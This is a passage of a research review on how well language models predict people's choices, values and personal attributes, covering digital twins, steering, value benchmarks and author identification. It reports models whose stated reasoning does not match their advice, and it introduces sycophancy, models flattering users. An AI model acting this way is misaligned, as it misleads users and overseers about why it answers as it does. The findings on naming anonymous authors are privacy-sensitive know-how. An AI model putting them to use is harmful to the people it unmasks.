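The first of these results is more damaging because it shows how much of a good score can come from the sequence alone. The result with the order to choose J is harder to interpret. Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and the transcripts showed them choosing other letters, so a careful human reader would also have concluded that they weren't following the order. Centaur predicted better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of that text. In Live Science's *Can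 AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute judged that four tasks shift the burden of proof but don't refute the wider programme.

In the best reply to the critics, Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a game of choosing between two slot machines and fed its own choices back to it, so it had no human history to copy. Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Copying habits is therefore unlikely to explain everything Centaur does, although this was only one of three such simulations.

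In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model called CORE from a few established principles of memory and learning. CORE has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur but predicted people's choices better in 47 of 62 studies. It may have had an advantage, because it was fitted to a newer collection of experiments than the one used to train Centaur. Even so, predicting button presses in a laboratory seems to require little knowledge of people's lives, so Centaur's accuracy is weaker evidence that it has such knowledge.

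CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments. When Binz and Schulz ran it through the experiments as a simulated participant, it was weakest in language and social judgment, where general knowledge about people matters. It reproduced only 7 of 12 known effects there, compared with all 11 in exploration tasks. A test of what language models have learned about people from their training text should therefore concentrate on language and social judgment.

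### One person's answers

Advice depends on the individual, and results for individuals are weaker. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. Its normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, was 0.85. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

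*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public alternative, collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 Americans and used them to build "digital twins", language models each prompted with one person's answers. The twins were 72% accurate on held-back questions, a normalised accuracy of 0.88.

Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins'. They gave partial credit for near misses, so answering 6 when the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. They also tried twins that knew less about the person:

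| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The model achieved nearly all of its above-chance accuracy without any information about the individual. The correlation column is more informative because it shows whether the twins of people who scored high on a question also scored high. Adding the 500 answers raised the correlation, but only to 0.20, which is still low. The twins were little better at estimating population averages. Peng and colleagues calculate that a twin-based estimate of the population's average answer was about as accurate as asking ten people.

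This doesn't show that people are unpredictable. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) used survey answers differently. They trained a small network, the value model, to compress a person's answers into 32 numbers. A second network turns those numbers into a steering vector, which the researchers add to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct while it answers new questions for that person.

The test used British and American respondents to the World Values Survey. Llama predicted 64.9% of the new answers correctly with the person's own profile, 63.3% with an average profile and 62.6% with somebody else's. With about 130 of the person's answers in the prompt, it got 62.3% right. Swapping in somebody else's profile is a useful control because any gain that remains can't come from knowing this person.

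The value model did much better without Llama, predicting 78.9% of the answers correctly. With no information about the person, it still got 72.7% right. On questions that divide people, adding that information raised its accuracy from 58.7% to 71.1%. So the earlier answers contained plenty of information about the individual, but Llama, a fairly old and small language model, made poor use of it. A stronger language model might do better, but a fair test would have to compare it with a small statistical model like the value model.

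VISTA can also select which questions to use. After each answer, it selects the question whose answer should be most informative about the remaining ones, and it stops when more questions would add little. On average it used 8 of 131 available questions and kept about 94% of the improvement that the full questionnaire would have given. That is promising for assistants that need information about a user quickly, although most chatbots must infer it from conversation instead of a questionnaire.

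### Stereotypes

A model with little information about a person may base its predictions on the person's group, and it may be wrong about the group too. *Population Fidelity* (2026) gives an example with three groups whose average attitudes are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. One imaginary model gives every group the same spread of answers. Another exaggerates the differences, making the averages 3.3, 5 and 6.7. A third swaps two of the groups. All three reproduce the answers of the population as a whole exactly, so a test of only the overall results would miss these errors. To find them, researchers have to compare the distances between groups and check whether any groups have been swapped.

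For individuals, the equivalent check is to score the answers that differ from the majority's separately. In the World Values Survey test, 27% of answers did. With the person's earlier answers in the prompt, Llama got only 16% of these right, while VISTA's steering got 41%. Giving a model evidence about the individual is therefore a remedy, but how well it works depends on how researchers supply that evidence.

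Profiles in a prompt can also produce caricatures. Using another survey, Xu and colleagues gave Llama each person's beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe or meaningful, then prompted it to write that person's opinion on topics such as medicine. In 78% of cases its texts repeated the world beliefs, compared with 1% when steering supplied the same information. However, in a multiple-choice version of the test, steering made predictions slightly worse for people who agreed with the majority.

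### Countries

Researchers also worry that models best predict people in rich Western countries. Much of the testing has used Americans, so a good average score could hide worse predictions elsewhere. Researchers can check by scoring each country separately and comparing the scores with national wealth.

Li and Ji did so for 62 countries and found that, with a basic prompt, a country's socioeconomic conditions didn't consistently predict how well models simulated its people. Only Chile, China and Portugal were among the ten countries that GPT-4o-mini predicted best on both individual answers and treatment effects. But improved prompts helped some countries more than others, and for individual answers the gains clearly tracked socioeconomic conditions. Better prompts can therefore raise average accuracy while widening the gap between countries.

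The most direct remedy, Imam's, is to give the model the country's published survey results and ask only how a group's answers differ from them, so that the model doesn't start from American assumptions. This works only where someone has recently run a survey, and the places models have the least information about may also have the fewest surveys.

### Memorised results

A model trained on a study's results can reproduce them even if it can't otherwise predict what people think or do. AI researchers call this contamination, and it could inflate the scores on every test in this section that uses published data. Researchers usually guard against it by testing only on results that came out after the model's training data ends. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the results of such studies.

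Vivalt used the same defence and added others. She blocked the models' web access and prompted them to list any results they had memorised. They listed none for the papers she used, but they listed results for some papers she had already excluded because their findings had been public earlier, so this check can detect leaked results. She also examined suspiciously exact forecasts and repeated the analysis without the papers the models had forecast best. A few badly forecast papers accounted for much of the total error, which widespread leaks would not produce.

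Using recent data is a weaker safeguard for surveys, because pollsters ask the same questions year after year. In one of Imam's tests, on data gathered after the release of the model underlying his own system, 85% of the items repeated questions from earlier years. Carrying forward each group's last known difference from the national result gave a distance of 0.041. The Claude models scored between 0.037 and 0.039, so anyone with the earlier results could have predicted the answers almost as accurately. Peng and colleagues' approach is stronger because they included newly written questions and put them to people whose earlier answers they already had.

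### Simulated users who talk like assistants

Companies increasingly test AI agents on simulated users, because testing on real ones is slow and expensive. But a language model playing a customer tends to stay polite, organised and cooperative, while real customers write "it doesn't work", lose patience and leave. An agent can therefore succeed with simulated users in conversations that real people would have abandoned.

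In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this bias in a model's activations. They had Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, reflect on each of 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted one role's average activations from the other's, which should cancel out the reflections' shared topic. The resulting direction pointed away from most assistant-like traits, such as cooperative and accommodating.

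When steered along this direction and prompted to write a request for help with flat-pack furniture, the model produced two short, plain sentences. When steered the opposite way, it wrote a request for the assistant to begin by laying out all the components on a clean, flat surface and checking them against the diagram. Steering at the best layer raised the score for how much its requests resembled a real user's from 1.5 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

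Steering was much less successful at making the model give up when a person would. Jeong and colleagues showed models real conversations of eight turns and asked after each turn whether the user would now leave. GPT-5.4 identified the right turn in 3.9% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%, while picking a turn at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Steering increased the share of conversations in which Qwen predicted that the user would leave from 48% to 67%, but hardly improved its timing. At the strongest setting, Qwen often predicted that the user would leave after the first turn.

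In a test where the model played a struggling maths student, steering made its messages more like real students' messages. It also exaggerated the behaviours in the model's instructions by about 18 percentage points on average and could reduce the differences between students. For now, the steering direction is more useful for detecting unrealistic simulations than for fixing them. Simulations were more realistic when the direction was more active, and its activity faded as conversations went on, so developers could use it to detect when a simulated user is starting to behave like an assistant again.

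## Do language models understand what people value?

A model can predict what someone will choose without representing why the choice matters to them. Suppose Elif has a job offer in Toronto, but her parents expect her to take over their bakery in Izmir, which her grandparents opened. She tells a chatbot that she has wanted to live abroad since she was fifteen, and that she would be ashamed to be the one who closed the bakery. A model trained on surveys might correctly predict that she will stay. But to advise her, a chatbot needs to know what she cares about and how much. A later start date in Toronto might help someone who loves the bakery, but not someone who is only afraid of moving.

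### Schwartz's circle

Many tests of models rely on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that guide a person's life across situations. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) distinguishes values from beliefs, which are about what is true, and from preferences, which are choices of one thing over another. Elif's wish to take the job is a preference, and the independence she hopes to gain from it is a value.

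Schwartz arranged ten values in a circle, in roughly this order: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to you), tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, so people who care about security tend to care about conformity too. Values on opposite sides conflict. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) describes two main oppositions. Power and achievement oppose benevolence and universalism, while self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition.

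The evidence for the circle comes from questionnaires. Respondents read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate from 1 to 6 how similar each one is to them. Because some people give everything a high rating, researchers often subtract each person's average. If Elif's average is 4.2 and she scores 5.2 on self-direction and 5.0 on tradition, her adjusted scores are 1.0 and 0.8. Researchers then calculate how strongly each pair of values correlates across people, and plot the values so that strongly correlated ones are close together. The values usually form a rough circle.

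The circle describes tendencies across many people, so one person can still score high on two opposite values, as Elif does. Yehudai and colleagues cite a finding that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value.

### Whose values?

Elif's values may differ from those of people in Izmir generally, and both may differ from what she would endorse after thinking it over for a year. The last of these is the hardest to measure. A questionnaire records only how people describe themselves on one day, and some describe the person they would like to be. Yun and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI systems should follow fair principles that people with different moral beliefs would endorse on reflection.

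### Knowing, applying and holding a value

A chatbot could know what a user values but fail to use that knowledge when it advises them. Its advice could also reflect values that its answers tend to favour no matter who is asking. Tests often fail to separate what a chatbot knows about a user's values from whether it uses that knowledge and which values it favours by default.

To test the chatbot's knowledge, researchers could ask it which of her values conflict. It passes if it answers that self-direction draws her to Toronto, that tradition and concern for her parents draw her to the bakery, and that both matter a great deal to her. It fails if it answers that she wants to leave and her family is holding her back. That answer treats tradition as pressure from other people, but she has said she would be ashamed to close the shop.

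To test whether the chatbot can apply its understanding of her values, they could ask it to help her decide. A good answer might suggest asking the employer for a later start, or finding out whether a cousin would run the bakery. If no arrangement can satisfy both values, the answer should explain what she would lose with each choice. A chatbot fails this test if it summarises the conflict correctly but then gives her only tips on Canadian visas.

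Researchers could test for the chatbot's own leanings by inventing a second user, Deniz, who has the same job offer and parents as Elif but describes the bakery as just a job. If the chatbot encourages both of them equally to go, its own leanings are probably deciding the answer. This is a realistic worry, since Yehudai and colleagues cite research in which language models often put universalism and self-direction ahead of power and tradition.

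### How values fit together

Yehudai and colleagues tested whether models know how values relate to each other and to behaviour. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly valued one thing, such as power, and gave them a short description of that value. The models then filled in Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire 100 times for each value. The researchers combined the answers into simulated populations, plotted the values as psychologists do for people, and compared the result with the human plot. A score of 1 would mean the two plots matched perfectly after rotating and resizing.

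Every model produced a circle. In the most realistic population, where just over half of the answers came from a model with no assigned value, the scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. However, a model told that it values "social status and prestige" needs little understanding of people to agree with a questionnaire item about status. The models' training data may also have included material about Schwartz's theory.

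Predicting behaviour from values is harder. Psychologists have measured how strongly each value goes with behaviour such as giving to charity, and the researchers checked whether the simulated people showed the same pattern. Averaged over the models, the correlation with the human pattern was 0.78 for a game about donating money and 0.73 for everyday behaviour, but only 0.45 for the choice of charitable cause and 0.39 for a questionnaire on helping and sharing. Earlier work found that models lean towards helpfulness even when told not to. This may explain the last result, because values can't predict who helps if nearly every simulated person is helpful.

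The variation most relevant to a chatbot replaced the description of a value with a completed questionnaire, so the model had to work out the person's values from their answers. Llama-3-8B's average correlation with the human patterns fell from 0.51 to 0.18. For GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, it was 0.66 with the description and 0.68 with the questionnaire. So at least some models can infer a dominant value without being told it. But each of these imaginary people had one dominant value, so a model that did well on them could still misjudge Elif, who has two that conflict.

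### From "curiosity" to a diary in the attic

A model might know what curiosity is without recognising it in a story. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, looked for a link between these two abilities inside six small open models. They used their own list of ten values, including curiosity, equality, courage and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 related sentences and 400 unrelated ones. The researchers collected short explanations of these sentences and had GPT-4o score each word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from a model's activations.

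The probes had learned only from abstract explanations, but they also worked on stories. In one example, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, and the word "curiosity" never appears. On average, each probe gave higher scores to stories about its own value than to stories about the other values. The same was true of written reasoning about decisions.

The researchers then used steering to test whether the models used this information. When they pushed activations along a value's direction, the models more often judged that a story was related to that value and more often chose the option that expressed it. Pushing the other way had the opposite effect. But steering didn't change the models' judgments about which abstract explanations were related to a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation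 is that steering may have little effect on judgments a model is already nearly certain about. The models were nearly certain about most of the abstract explanations, and the researchers had removed clear-cut cases from the stories and decisions but not from the explanations.

The experiment is good evidence that small models connect a value concept with events and use that concept in decisions. It's weaker evidence that their concepts match people's, because GPT-4o supplied the scores. Three newer language models largely agreed with the probes about the stories, but that isn't a comparison with people either. The probes might also respond to typical ingredients of a curiosity story, such as attics and hidden objects, without detecting who is curious.

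Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, built their benchmark around who holds each value. For 2,865 news articles, they asked models which of 54 values a particular person or organisation was acting on or against. In a report on a collapsed dam, for example, the rescuers might be acting on the value of safety and the mining company against it. A model that noticed only that the article was about safety would misjudge the company.

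They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. A perfect score is 100. Among the models that received only instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 47, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46. The commercial models' main difficulty was deciding which of the 54 values applied. They named the right value but reversed its direction only about 1% to 3% of the time.

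The score of 47 may be low partly because of the labels. Language models settled 91% of them, and people checked only the remaining 9%, which were the hardest cases. In a separate check of a sample, people judged about 84% of the value labels correct. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 13 with instructions alone but 55 after training on the benchmark's examples. It probably learned how this benchmark applies its labels and little about human values, which suggests that the low scores partly reflect unfamiliar labelling rules. A better comparison would give the same instructions to people who hadn't seen the labels before.

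### The model's own leanings

*VAL-BENCH* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether models keep the same position when a user argues from the other side. It uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts built from sections of Wikipedia about controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes that they are a necessary part of economic development. Another language model scores the two answers from 0 for complete contradiction to 100 for complete consistency, so a model would score low if it condemned sweatshops in the first answer and called them a way out of poverty in the second.

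Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4o 25 and GPT-5's chat version 19. These scores don't measure knowledge of what people value. A model that always defended sweatshops would score as well as one that always condemned them, and a model that refused both prompts would get full marks. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score, 69, but it refused at least one prompt in 46% of pairs. A model could get a very low score by accurately describing what supporters of sweatshops care about in answer to one prompt and what opponents care about in answer to the other. That ability would help Elif, because her chatbot has to describe both sides of her conflict.

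Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared models' stated values with their advice. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone needs guidance. For each one, a model first said whether advice to that person should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice, once directly and once after reasoning in four steps. A second model identified the values in the advice, and the researchers measured how well they matched the stated ones, with 1 as a perfect match:

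| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning that a model appears to reason from principles but doesn't act on them. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It more often kept security and universalism. The researchers suggest post-training may favour values that sound socially acceptable.

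Some of this gap may be harmless. The scoring treats a value that the advice doesn't mention as neutral, and a short reply can't promote every value the model has endorsed. It is also normal to consider a value and then set it aside. If GPT-4o considered the higher salary in Toronto and decided that it mattered little to Elif, it would be right to leave it out of its advice. The fall after reasoning is stronger evidence of a problem, because the scoring was the same in both conditions. However, Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four models, improved after reasoning.

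Correcting the advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. When other models compared GPT-4o's direct advice with its stated values and rewrote it, the match rose from 0.45 to 0.58. Revising only the reasoning left it at 0.44. The rewriting system used the same judge that scored the results, which could have inflated the gain. But people who compared the answers without knowing which was which also chose the rewritten ones about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties.

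None of this shows that the stated values were right for the person asking. A model could state that advice to Elif should encourage self-direction and discourage tradition, and then urge her to go to Toronto. Its advice would match the values it stated, but it would still have misunderstood her.

### Acceptable answers and moral competence

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues discusses a similar gap in tests of moral judgment. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their distinction between moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the *Nature* paper's co-authors works, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. Acceptable answers in past cases provide little reassurance there if nobody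 knows what produced them.

Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning given in the answer. Haas and colleagues recommend tests designed to expose a model's failures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties they raise: moral judgments depend on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks instead of a stable one.

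*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) identifies weaknesses in earlier tests that make acceptable answers too easy to produce. Many tests highlight the morally relevant facts in advance and score only the verdict. They also rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information. Before recommending anything to Elif, a competent adviser would ask whether anyone else could run the bakery.

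Researchers disagree about how well current models do. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared human-written scoring guides for moral cases with guides written by frontier models. The models' guides included 83% to 89% of the considerations in the human ones, which is strong evidence that models can identify what matters in a case but weaker evidence that they act on it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some justified their choices with more advanced moral reasoning than the choices reflected. Both findings can be true, because a model can list the right considerations without using them.

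Many of these tests compare a model's answers with human answers, which is a problem when people's values differ. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* therefore proposes testing the structure of a model's judgments before deciding which values it should have. Similarly, in the comparison of Elif with Deniz, researchers can see that the advice should depend on what the bakery means to Elif without deciding whether she should go to Toronto.

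### Asking the people themselves

Yun and colleagues checked a chatbot's account of people's values with the people themselves. Twenty participants chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to act like a curious friend, with no mention of values. The participants also completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers 19 narrower values. A model then used each person's chats to predict their answers.

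The model predicted 30% of the answers exactly and 64% to within one point. Always answering 4 on the six-point scale would be within a point of every 3, 4 or 5, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. For one value, freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model was within a point 75% of the time but scored 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 means no better than chance. It did best on humility, at 0.48, and achievement, at 0.41. Across all the values, it tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, which is the mistake that would hurt Elif most.

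Some of the model's errors came from reading too much into small details. It concluded that one man didn't care about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Other errors came from topics people hadn't discussed. Another man never mentioned national security, so the model rated its importance to him as 2, while he had rated it 5. But the model correctly inferred a third man's concern for national stability from his interest in strategy games, AI risk and law school.

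The participants also rated answers an AI wrote on their behalf to questions they ask potential friends, such as what love means to them. On a scale from 1 to 6, answers based on their chats averaged 4.8 and answers based on their questionnaire averaged 4.6. Answers based on random values averaged 3.7, so a pleasant, general reply gets a fairly good rating without any knowledge of the person. When participants compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their questionnaire and 5 preferred the AI's.

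Afterwards, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values, and 7 agreed that it can have them. The participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, so their answers are little guide to what the public thinks. People's judgments are also an unreliable check, because a fluent explanation can change them. The man who had rated national security a 5 read the model's reasons for giving it a 2 and decided the model was right. He may have recognised something true about himself, or the explanation may have led him to disown a value he holds. Researchers could get some evidence of which happened by asking him the same question a few weeks later, without showing him the explanation again.

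## How accurate is a model's picture of the person it is talking to?

A chatbot usually has to infer who its user is from ordinary requests, such as help with an email or a rash.

The 2024 LessWrong post *Language Models Model Us* tested how much a model could infer about a person from a few paragraphs of their writing. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 essays that people had written for the dating site OkCupid in 2012, about 300 words per person, and asked, for example, whether the writer was male or female. The writers had stated this information on the site, so the researchers could check the answers.

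They scored the model's probabilities with the Brier score. To calculate it, take each possible answer's probability, subtract 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, square the results and add them up. If a model gives 80% to "female" and 20% to "male", and the author is a woman, the score is:

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

If the author is a man, the same prediction scores 1.28. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible score is 2, and always answering 50/50 gives 0.5. Confident mistakes therefore score much worse than hesitant ones.

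GPT-3.5 correctly guessed the gender of an essay's author 86% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.27, even though the researchers had left out essays containing words that revealed it. It was right about ethnicity 82% of the time and about college education 79% of the time. It was right 66% of the time about whether the author was over 30, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common group. But its Brier score for age was 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.50 for using each group's share as its predicted probability, so its age predictions were overconfident.

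GPT-3.5 did worst on sexual orientation, which it got right for 67% of authors. Answering "straight" for everyone would have been right for 93%. At most 7 of the 33 errors per 100 authors could have involved people who were not straight, so at least 26 must have been straight people whom it mislabelled. It gave too much weight to small cues and too little to how common each group is.

### Naming the author

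The best models of late 2026 can often name the person who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Nobody had published those reviews or their authors' names, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year.

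Some of this comes from knowing who works on which topics. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords describing a new research paper and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. One of them was an author of the paper 12% of the time. The figure was 53% when the model was given the title and abstract, and 76% when it read the full text and named the author directly. The test used only 34 papers, but it suggests that the writing or the detailed content gives the model a good deal of information beyond the topic.

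The model can identify only people whose writing it has probably seen before. The researchers asked Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with each Reddit username, then had it guess five times who wrote each comment. It was right all five times for 93% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, and for 0.4% of comments by those it rated completely unfamiliar. Its confidence also helped predict whether it was right. When it put its chance of being right at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

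A model that recognises a user can draw on what it has learned about them, and might treat them differently as a result. Most users have no public record it could have learned from, so the model has only the conversation.

### Strangers

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested how accurately a model could infer facts about strangers from 240 synthetic conversations. The model inferred roughly nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. First guesses were more accurate for demographic and socioeconomic facts (80.4%) than for attributes related to mental health (74.6%).

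Real conversations are harder for a model to draw accurate facts from. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B list lasting facts about users from both kinds of conversation, then asked people whether the text supported each one. The raters judged an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations to be problematic. Of the problematic attributes, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as recording that a user is learning French after one request for a translation. Another 16% confused the task with the person. For example, when one user asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience.

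Many of these errors are easy to fix. The researchers trained a small classifier to flag poorly supported attributes, which the model then revised. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. But the annotators agreed only modestly, and they were judging whether the evidence was good enough, so a claim they rejected could still be true. For example, the user with one translation request might really be learning French.

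In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) used a system to generate inferences about 18 people from their ChatGPT histories, then asked each person to rate about twelve of them, since only the user can say whether an inference is accurate. Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate and another 10% as both inaccurate and uncomfortable to read. The system made familiar mistakes, such as treating a detail in a job description that one participant had pasted in as a fact about that person, and treating another's single request as a habit. The 77% isn't the rate for a typical inference, because participants chose half of the inferences and the system chose the other half for being sensitive.

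### Preferences that users don't mention

A model can also ask questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models ask the right ones. In one task, a simulated user asks for restaurants in Mumbai but doesn't mention that they avoid spicy food. The assistant can ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and writes a recommendation after each turn. A language model judge checks whether the recommendation fits all of the user's hidden preferences. The other two tasks were playing 20 Questions and writing a summary to the user's taste.

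Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending mostly on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. With three hidden preferences, all the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care but 20% to 50% on shopping. In the Mumbai example, GPT-4o-mini asked general questions and learned about the spicy food with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions of India, then dishes from Maharashtra, then festivals, and reached dietary restrictions on its fifth.

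The most frequent errors came after the assistant had discovered a preference. Its later answer neglected, contradicted or only partly accounted for what the user had said. So a failed recommendation doesn't prove that the model never learned what the user wanted.

The scoring was generous, since an assistant passed if any one of up to ten recommendations was right, but all four assistants were small models that are now old. Each shopping or travel result is based on ten simulated users. When Tsaknakis and colleagues let the simulated users comment on draft summaries, GPT-4o-mini's success on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%. Real users may be less patient or less clear about what they want.

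### Filling in the gaps

Models often guess about a user instead of asking. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about an imaginary user, usually a job and a hobby or two, and then had them do six tasks for that user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Another model sorted every claim they made about the user by how well the three facts supported it.

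Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of claims were based only on a stereotype or on nothing at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at about 35%. Invention was about three times as common as stereotyping. The rate of unsupported claims depended heavily on the task. It was 27% for choosing a gift and 59% for describing the apartment. Nobody can describe a stranger's apartment without making things up, so the 59% mainly shows that models rarely refuse or ask. The judge counted lucky guesses as unsupported, so these rates measure how often models make unsupported claims, not how often they are wrong.

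An invented detail in a gift suggestion does little harm unless the system stores it. In a pilot, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile of the user over eight rounds. Most models added 5 to 15 inferred attributes per round, and the five that added them fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of earlier ones. The pilot is weak evidence about commercial products because it had only two imaginary users and the prompt told the models to keep earlier attributes.

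Asking a model to check its own claims helps only partly. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49% as unsupported. Self-checks helped identify the worst claims within a single model's output. But models that classed fewer of their own claims as unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims, although this pattern is uncertain because it comes from only twelve models.

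### When hobbies outweigh what users say

A model has less excuse for guessing who users are once they have said so. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied what happens when users state who they are and then mention interests that people associate with another group. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, the user opens with a neutral greeting or a personal detail, such as "I am 16 years old", then asks for advice in six more rounds. The requests mention foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral or stereotypical of some age, gender, race or social class.

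The researchers tested three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, in two ways. They used probes to look inside the models, and they asked the models questions as the user. These questions were either direct, such as "What is my race?", or indirect, such as a request for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture.

When users stated their group and then discussed neutral topics, the models mostly retained that information. At the end of the conversation, probes on Llama still identified the group correctly over 90% of the time, though accuracy for age in OLMo fell to 67%.

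When users hadn't stated their race, stereotypes had a large effect. The probe on Gemma returned "Asian" in 7% of conversations about neutral topics and 99% of those about stereotypically Asian topics. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly. But when Llama wrote the festival story after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, it described Korean street food and K-pop.

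Stereotypes sometimes outweighed even what users had explicitly said about themselves. When users introduced themselves as white or non-binary and then mentioned another group's stereotypical interests, the probe on Gemma returned the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The same happened whenever the interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. In these cases, it returned the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated one 24% to 39%. The probe on Llama returned the wrong gender in up to 39% of conversations.

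The probe results may exaggerate the problem. The researchers trained the probes only on users' introductions, and Holmov and colleagues found that such probes are much less reliable in natural conversation. The models' answers don't depend on probes, and they show a narrower effect. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often in its indirect answers, and only for gender, by 8 to 26 percentage points. This is still an error, since the user had stated their gender a few messages earlier.

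Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct it by steering the models towards the stated group. Afterwards, the models gave that group the highest probability in at least 77% of conversations. When steered too strongly, they answered with only the group's name. When users hadn't stated their group, steering towards "no information" did not work, and the models' indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. So it is easier for a developer to make a model use the group a user has stated than to stop it from guessing. The stereotypes were mostly American and the models are now old, so the rates may be quite different in current chatbots.

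### Expecting users to want reassurance

A wrong guess about what the user wants can do more harm than a wrong guess about gender. Someone who asks "did I do something wrong?" may want an honest opinion or comfort. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues proposed in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) that chatbots flatter people partly because they assume the person wants comfort.

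They first asked models to state their assumptions. In the open-ended version, a model reads a message and lists its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each. In the structured version, it scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine points, including whether the user is right and whether they want validation, emotional support, information or objectivity. The messages included requests for personal advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, trivia questions and ordinary chatbot conversations.

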